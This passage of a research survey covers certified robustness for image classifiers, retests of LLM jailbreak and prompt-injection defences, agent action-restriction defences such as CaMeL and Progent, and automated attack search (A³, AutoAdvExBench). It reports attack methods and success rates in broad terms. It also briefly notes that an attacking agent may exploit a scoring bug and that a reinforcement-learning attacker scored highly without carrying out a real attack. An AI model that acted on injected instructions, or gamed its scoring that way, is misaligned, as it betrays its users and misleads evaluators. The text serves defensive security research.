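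If 1% of the noise crosses that surface, the surface is 2.326 standard deviations, or 1.16, from x. If the attacker moves the image 1.0 towards it, the surface is still 0.16 away and the correct label gets 63% of the votes. The vote ties only when the image has moved 1.16. No other arrangement of the same 1% lets a smaller move change the result.

A linear classifier is this worst case, so its certificate is exact. In the linear example, the point (3, 1) is 1.6 from the boundary. With noise of σ = 0.5, 99.93% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side. That fraction corresponds to 3.2 standard deviations, so the certified radius is 0.5 · 3.2 = 1.6, the same as the actual distance.

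### What the certificate covers, and what it costs

The proof applies to the smoothed classifier g and guarantees almost nothing about the base classifier f. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28, so practically none of the noisy copies are within 1.16 of the original. f could therefore mislabel x and everything in a tiny ball around it without affecting the vote. A defender who computes a certificate for g and then uses f alone has no guarantee.

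The noise also hides much of the image, so an ordinary network usually makes a poor base classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a way to avoid training the base classifier from scratch.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound stays below 1, which limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.75 for 100 copies and about 1.9 for 100,000.

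Returning a label without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet, processing 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this happen often by aiming for such near-ties.

Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best noise level for each radius. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and its certified radius is at least the stated one.

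| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, an L2 change of 0.5 is a third of a brightness step per value.

High dimension makes this certificate much weaker under L-infinity. A change of epsilon in each of d values has an L2 length of epsilon · √d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. The radius of 1.16 covers about 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1/255 on an ImageNet photograph. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would take an L2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 samples, that requires a noise standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

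Cohen and colleagues point out that higher resolution partly compensates, because large pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise. Shrinking a 224-by-224 picture to 56 by 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels and cuts the noise to a quarter. This helps only if the classifier doesn't need the fine detail that averaging removes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training to get larger L2 radii, and methods that certify regions of other shapes. It also notes a series of negative results on smoothing.

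### Exact and bound-based proofs

Other methods certify the network itself, without noise. Exact methods turn the network into logical constraints or an integer optimisation problem, then find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that these methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, and that even networks of that size needed training that limited what they could learn.

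Bound-based methods are faster but may fail to certify an input that is safe. The simplest method computes a range of possible values at each layer. In the linear example, if each input at (3, 1) can change by up to 0.5, the score stays between 4.5 and 11.5, which proves that the label cannot change. In a deep network the ranges become too wide, because the method does not track how values vary together. If two internal values are always equal and range from −1 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of −2 to 2.

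Training can keep the ranges tight, but it greatly reduces accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of up to 62.7% at 2/255, for a network with 79.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Two networks reached the best figure at 8/255, 35.3%, and the more accurate of them labelled only 52.0% of unaltered images correctly. That network's accuracy under attack was 35.7%, so at most 0.4% of the images were robust but uncertified. The gap between 35% and the best adversarially trained network's 75% comes mainly from how certified networks have to be built and trained.

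### Whether only certificates count

No later attack can overturn a proof of robustness, apart from the small chance of a sampling error in randomised smoothing. After so many defences have been broken, it is tempting to accept only those with a proof.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, though, the best adversarially trained network's measured robust accuracy would have to fall by 40 points before the network did worse than the best certified one. The 2017 network's robust accuracy has fallen by less than two points. A user who expects such attacks and insists on a certificate would lose more than 40 points of ordinary accuracy to rule out a collapse in robust accuracy that well-tested adversarially trained networks have so far not suffered.

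A network certified in one norm can also be weak in another. The 2025 paper's network limits how fast its outputs can change, which certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for L2 changes of up to 36/255, or 0.14. Under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, its accuracy was only 21.0%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover those changes because their L2 length can reach 1.74.

A certified radius also does not match the set of changes that preserve an image's meaning. If neighbouring values in a CIFAR-10 photograph typically differ by 0.1, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel is an L2 change of about 5.5, far outside the radius of 1.16, although the picture still shows the same thing. A large enough radius can also include images whose true class has changed, as it had for at least some of the 727 invalid images, and for those the certificate would guarantee the wrong label. A certificate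 proves only that the classifier's label stays the same within the radius, and that label may be wrong even for the original image.

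## 2023 to 2026: testing defences of language models

Adversarial training and certification both start from a perturbation budget. Researchers had no such budget for large language models, which write text one short fragment (a token) at a time. They mostly study two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has ruled out, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models connected to tools that send messages, move money or run programs.

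### What carries over from image classifiers

A filter that labels text as safe or malicious is an ordinary classifier with a decision boundary, and an attacker can search for text on the wrong side of it. As with other classifiers, one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack proves little. The margin means much less for text, because text is discrete and nothing lies halfway between two words. The attacker may also rewrite everything, so an attack that shares no words with the original text counts as much as one that differs by a letter.

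In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks and defences are poorly defined for language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within a set limit, such as 8/255, whereas success against a language model depends on whether the answer is harmful, which is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers usually allow any input, but getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence on request does not reveal a meaningful weakness. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacks on an image classifier trivial. Defenders who cannot bound the permitted inputs have no worst case to train against or certify.

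Gradients also help much less against language models than against image classifiers. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran a gradient attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. When they replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, the success rate was about 33% instead of 25%. On a larger set of tasks, a search attack that used only the model's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the gradient attack. With image classifiers, a query-only attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking, but this model had no added defence that could have masked its gradients. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's weaker results to unstable optimisation at reasonable computing budgets.

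Rando and colleagues report that some researchers do not share their pessimism. Some think the new problems are messier because they are real security problems, unlike the "toy" problem of small pixel changes. Others consider jailbreaks simpler in principle, since the defender only has to prevent certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier has to get every label right. Rando's team accept that a demonstrated attack can be valuable even where harm is hard to define, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions.

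### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Testers can score an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but to score a jailbreak they usually ask a second language model whether the answer is harmful. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a dedicated classifier caught 97% of harmful answers, while three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. If 40 of 100 answers were harmful, then with the precision and recall in that study, the classifier would flag about 47 answers, the best of the three language models about 30 and the worst about 3. The paper recommends checking each judge against a sample of human labels and correcting the reported success rate for the judge's false positives.

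*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on answers from four open models under five attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after a correction for false positives. That attack generates many answers and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so each extra answer is another chance for a false positive to count as a success.

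Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools, then uses ordinary code to check whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the agent sent the attacker's email. When Hofer's team compared a language-model judge with these checks on Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every successful attack, but nearly half of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

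### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a retest much like those of 2018 and 2020. It covered twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally published for most of these defences were near zero, but in the retest the rates were above 90% for most of the twelve. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

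The study considered three levels of access: to the full model, to its output scores, and to its final text alone. It used four types of attack, which relied on gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. For each defence, the team ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | over 95% |
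| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out text that looks like an attack | over 90% each |
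| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a model a secret test task to see whether the outside text diverts it | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The first two rows show how misleading a fixed test can be. When the team ran AgentDojo's built-in attacks against these two prompting defences, success rates were as low as 1%. Fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each one's original evaluation, so the tasks and models differ.

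The three trained defences learned from attacks that were prepared in advance or found by weak methods. This repeated a mistake made with early image networks, which were trained on FGSM examples and then failed against PGD.

More than 500 people entered the study's human competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, since it sets the best of hundreds of attackers against one program. Even so, it reverses the pattern for image classifiers, where programs such as PGD use little computation and find adversarial examples far better than people do. Defenders of language models have no automated attack as dependable as PGD. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask inventors to spend time attacking their own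 defences by hand, in the spirit of the 2019 guidelines, and to make those defences easy for outsiders to try.

Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker got high scores without carrying out a meaningful attack, so the team checked every reported success by hand.

### How much effort to allow the attacker

Nasr's team assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not consider how much of it an attack used. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues instead that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, because perfect robustness is the wrong goal. It measures how many arithmetic operations an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. The number needed to break a model varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

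Low success rates per attempt can give a similar impression of safety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% (one in 200 attempts) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers do not present these as real-world frequencies, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But attacks succeeded against every model, and the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

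Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can make repeated attempts on the same target. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of the hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure of 63.0% suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others. Repetition also raised the success rate in Hofer's tests of GPT-5, where the best attack worked in 4.7% of trials but succeeded at least once in four independent runs on 30% of the tasks.

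The number of attempts can therefore do part of what epsilon does for images, and a curve of success against attempts is more informative than any one point on it. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, varied only the number of rounds, and the attacker could learn from earlier replies. Success rates rose from 0–1% after the first round to 8.3–19.0% after fifteen. Other tests in 2026 allowed very different amounts of effort. *AttriGuard* gave an attacker 200 evaluations per case against its own defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, allowed at most ten rounds per web page, with an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The average success rate was about 92% against 21 defence set-ups. The study counted a success only when the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file, and recorded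 separately whether the agent had merely been diverted.

Human competitions also continue. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers ran their competition repeatedly up to August 2026, and a three-week contest followed, with prizes for attacks on production agents.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how much less useful the defence makes the model to ordinary users, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. This loss is hard to measure because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks. Nasr's team found that the filters they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and would have raised many more if made strict enough to catch the new attacks.

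*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten defences stopped attacks and how much they reduced agents' usefulness. With no attack present, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Warnings in the prompt can reduce usefulness less. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, added instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though the loss of usefulness varied between models. Separate guard models left the success rate at about 44%. These attacks were fixed, so the figures are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts.

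### Defences that restrict what an agent may do

All twelve defences in the 2025 retest are designed to prevent a model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. Other defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled, and they limit what can happen next. For example, when a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, a program outside the model can allow the agent to read messages but block it from sending any. A planted instruction may then fool the model completely without causing an email to be sent.

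*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, one of the best-known designs, as using two language models. One turns the user's request into a program that specifies which tools to call. The other reads the untrusted material but cannot change that program. Progent instead checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

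Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for such defences comes from fixed attacks, which had made the other defences look strong. They propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and targets every part the defence depends on, including the labels that mark data as trusted and the users who approve actions. The protocol also asks testers to report how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much computation the defence adds.

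In their own small trial on a weak open model, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack used a single handwritten template with no optimisation, and they acknowledge that it may simply have been poor. They work for a company that sells agent security tools. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

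Ma's team used a stronger attacker. It had six rounds to improve each injection, with a language model proposing the changes, and learned only how often each version had worked. These are results for agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older model:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
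| DRIFT | restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, with no clear increase over the fixed attack. DRIFT may have weakened because it partly relies on a language model to detect instructions that conflict with the user's task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, a newer defence that tracks where data came from, reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

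Ma and colleagues present their benchmark partly as an answer to the 2025 retest, whose attacks are hard to repeat because they often needed a person's help. However, the benchmark gives an attacker only six rounds. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time in the benchmark and 71% in the retest. These figures come from different models and tasks, but the gap is a reason not to treat 28% as the highest rate an attacker could reach.

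The attack's success rate can also depend on how specific the user's request is. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17% of tasks where the user had spelled out the action and its details, and on 54% where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at most 11% for every type of task. For many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only reading, which stops the attacker but can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

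Rules of this kind are easiest to write when each tool does one thing. The agents in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark have a single tool, the command line, which can do almost anything, so a rule that only lists permitted tools would hardly restrict them.

A simple check in ordinary code can work well when the forbidden result is easy to specify. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that inspected each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the defender knew the secrets in advance, and no comparable program can recognise every harmful answer.

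Restricting an agent's actions also does not prevent some harms. An injected document can still make an agent give its user a misleading summary, which CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent. The CaMeL paper also shows that information can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. If the user's task requires a payment, the policy has to permit payments. Narisetty et al. leave open whether an optimised attack could reach its goal using only permitted actions.

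## 2021 to 2026: programs and AI agents that build adaptive attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it saves testers work but does not adapt to each one. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues stated that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they had retested. They sorted their methods into six themes, such as choosing a consistent loss or targeting the component a defence depends on, and no attack illustrated more than four. They began each attack with a guess, based on the defence's paper and code, about what the original evaluation had missed. When an attempt failed, they used the reasons for the failure to plan the next one.

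But the same study found that well-known techniques were enough to break every defence. If an expert mostly selects and combines existing techniques, a program could try the combinations instead. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a program, A³, which needs the defended model's code but not its training data.

### The parts and the search

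A³ builds an attack from three kinds of parts:

- *Changes to the network.* The program can delete any step whose input and output have the same dimensions. It can also apply BPDA, in which the stand-in for a step is either "no change at all" or one of two small networks trained to imitate the step.
- *Losses.* These include the training loss, the Carlini–Wagner loss, AutoAttack's DLR loss and logit matching. Most can be targeted or untargeted, and the program can compute them from logits or from probabilities.
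- *Attack algorithms.* There are eight, from FGSM to Auto-PGD and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps, random starts and the use of EOT.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program narrows them down in stages.

1. It runs Auto-PGD on altered versions of the network, first with BPDA at each possible place and then with each removable step deleted. It keeps the version that produces the most adversarial examples for the real defence.
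2. It tries 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination. Any attack that exceeds a time limit, usually between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, drops out.
3. It tests the best 16 combinations on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, then keeps the winner. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas testing all 64 combinations on 400 images would take 25,600.
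4. It sets aside the images that the winner fooled and repeats the search on the rest, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

An adversarial example found with a step of the defence removed may fail when the step is restored, as (2.03, −0.29) did on the linear classifier that rounds its inputs. The program therefore checks every candidate on the unaltered defence.

The last stage favours attacks that complement each other. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images, B succeeds on 55 of those 60, and C succeeds on only 20, including 15 that A misses. B is the second-best attack by itself but adds nothing to A, so the program picks C.

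The best stand-in to use in BPDA also differs between defences. Against thermometer encoding, a 50-step attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with "no change" as the stand-in, and to 3.7% with the larger of the two trained networks. Against defences that compress the image as a JPEG, "no change" worked best, because the trained stand-ins could overfit the limited data.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on several of the models. On ten models, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other fourteen, the two were about equally strong, and A³'s attacks typically ran twice as fast, excluding the time spent searching for them. The table gives some of the results.

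| Defence | Budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading adversarially trained networks | about 8/255 | 57.1% to 62.8% | 57.2% to 62.8% |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 4/255 | 19.8% | 11.1% |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.9% | 63.6%, or 17.7% with more time |
| Stutz and others' detector | 0.03 | 77.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with eight attacks |

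No result changed by more than 0.1 percentage points on the five adversarially trained networks, which have no unusual component for an attack to adapt to.

The two largest gains needed more computation than the standard search. For the adversarially trained k-WTA network, Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image. The resulting attack ran for 38 hours, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than a better design. Three of the other large gains were on models that added a defence, such as random rotation of the image, to an existing network.

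A program that only reassembles the attacks that first broke a defence would add little. Yao and colleagues therefore compared A³ with three attacks that experts had designed by hand and that were not among its parts:

- Stutz and others had reduced their own detector's accuracy to 31.6% with a combination of attacks. A³ reached 26.9% with a sequence of eight.
- On another k-WTA network, Tramèr and colleagues had estimated the slope of the loss from many noisy copies of the image, which left 0.16% accuracy. Yao and colleagues removed this technique from A³, which then found another attack that left 2.3%.
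- The detector that checks both stability under noise and closeness to the boundary had fallen to 0% under a search along a line. A³ left it at 3.1%, using a fairly weak form of PGD. The weakness helped, because the attack did not produce the overconfident predictions that the detector catches.

The expert's attack was still slightly stronger in two of the three cases, but A³ came close enough to show that those two defences had failed.

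These results contradict the literal claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but part of the argument still holds. People invented the parts that A³ uses, and they first used some of them, such as BPDA, to break defences that were among the 24. A³ also can't replace a working component of a defence with a different one throughout the search, as the attackers of the 2024 ensemble did when they swapped CrossMax for a plain average. Yao and colleagues saw A³ as taking over the trial and error. They accepted that experts would still have to design new kinds of attack, which they thought in 2021 that fully automated programs could not do.

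### Agents that start from the code

A³ starts with a working model whose steps it can edit. Getting research code to that point can take most of an attacker's time, as it did for Athalye's team in 2018. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could both prepare the code and carry out the attack. The preprint appeared in March, and a conference paper with newer models followed in July.

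To collect defences for the preprint, the researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server in ten years. They found 211 papers with suitably varied defences and public code, but could get only 46 to run, usually because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some papers proposed several defences and other researchers had rebuilt some of them. For comparison, the benchmark also has 24 teaching versions, which are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to be as short and clear as possible.

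For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return 1,000 altered images. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this without examining how the agent made the images.

General-purpose coding agents did not break a single defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four stages, much as a human attacker would:

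1. *Forward pass.* Write a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. *Usable gradient.* Make that function differentiable.
3. *One-step attack.* Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points towards adversarial examples.
4. *Iterated attack.* Extend this to many steps, as in PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model got through each stage.

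| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Usable gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21% in the preprint). Half of its 40 failures came in the first stage, before it had attacked anything. Many defences alter the image in ordinary Python code that is hard to rewrite as operations on arrays. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct function but did not identify it as correct, because the outputs differed slightly from run to run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

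The later failures mostly involved gradient masking, which is also the usual obstacle for human attackers. In one case the agent wrapped a non-differentiable step in code that returned the sum of the pixel values as its gradient, which satisfied the second stage but was useless for the third. When masked gradients blocked the iterated attack, the agent never found a correct fix. Access to the defence's paper did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Even giving the model an existing paper that had broken the defence did not significantly raise its success rate.

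The same agents did much better on the teaching versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13, even though it had done better on the real code, so an agent's results on the teaching versions are a poor guide to its results on the original defences.

The July version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that the best combination of agents tested broke 37%. On the teaching versions, the figures were 79% and 87%.

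All of these scores come from models more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Anthropic tested models on a different security task, exploiting known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made progress on the next stage of an exploit. In 2026, AI agents also improved on more than 30 published methods of attacking language models, and *Claudini* (2026) proposes making such automated search the minimum test for any defence.

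### What cheaper attacks change

Automation reduces the time and money needed to check a defence. A³'s standard search took between 40 minutes and 17 hours per defence on a single graphics card, and the agents in the March preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The 2019 guidelines recommended independent retests, which were rare because they took an expert's time. A reviewer could now run one before accepting a paper, if the paper's code runs. Code often fails to run, as it did for 165 papers, although better agents may be able to repair some of it.

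A reviewer can also trust a successful attack without trusting the program that found it. If the altered images are within the budget and the complete defence mislabels them, the defence's claim of robustness is wrong. This check needs code separate from the attack's, because an agent told to lower a score may exploit a bug in the scoring, and the human attackers of the 2024 ensemble once exceeded their budget by accident.

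As with AutoAttack, researchers who try many versions of a defence and publish the one that scores best may have picked one that merely obstructs the program's attacks. A larger search space makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Real attackers can use the same tools, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. As programs and agents take over the work of writing attacks, defenders can rely less on the hope that few attackers have the skill to target a particular product. For now the tools mainly threaten models whose code and weights are public, since A³ needs the implementation and the agents in the benchmark had the source code. Defenders can run the search first, but they have to fix every serious weakness it finds, and an attacker can still succeed by finding one they missed.

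A failed automated attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. The adversarially trained k-WTA network looked robust until the search was given more time. In the March preprint, the best agent failed against 20 defences because it could not get a working forward pass, which is no evidence that they are robust. A tester should therefore report how far the attack got as well as the final accuracy. The doubt is greater for language models, since Nasr and colleagues observed in 2025 that expert humans still routinely succeeded where existing automated attacks had failed.

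Zimmermann and colleagues' planted adversarial examples could help to show whether a search for attacks on an image classifier failed because it was too weak. The tester would have to run the search's final attack, with its settings unchanged, on the modified copy of the defence that contains the planted examples. A new search on the copy might adapt to it and find a different attack that works only there.
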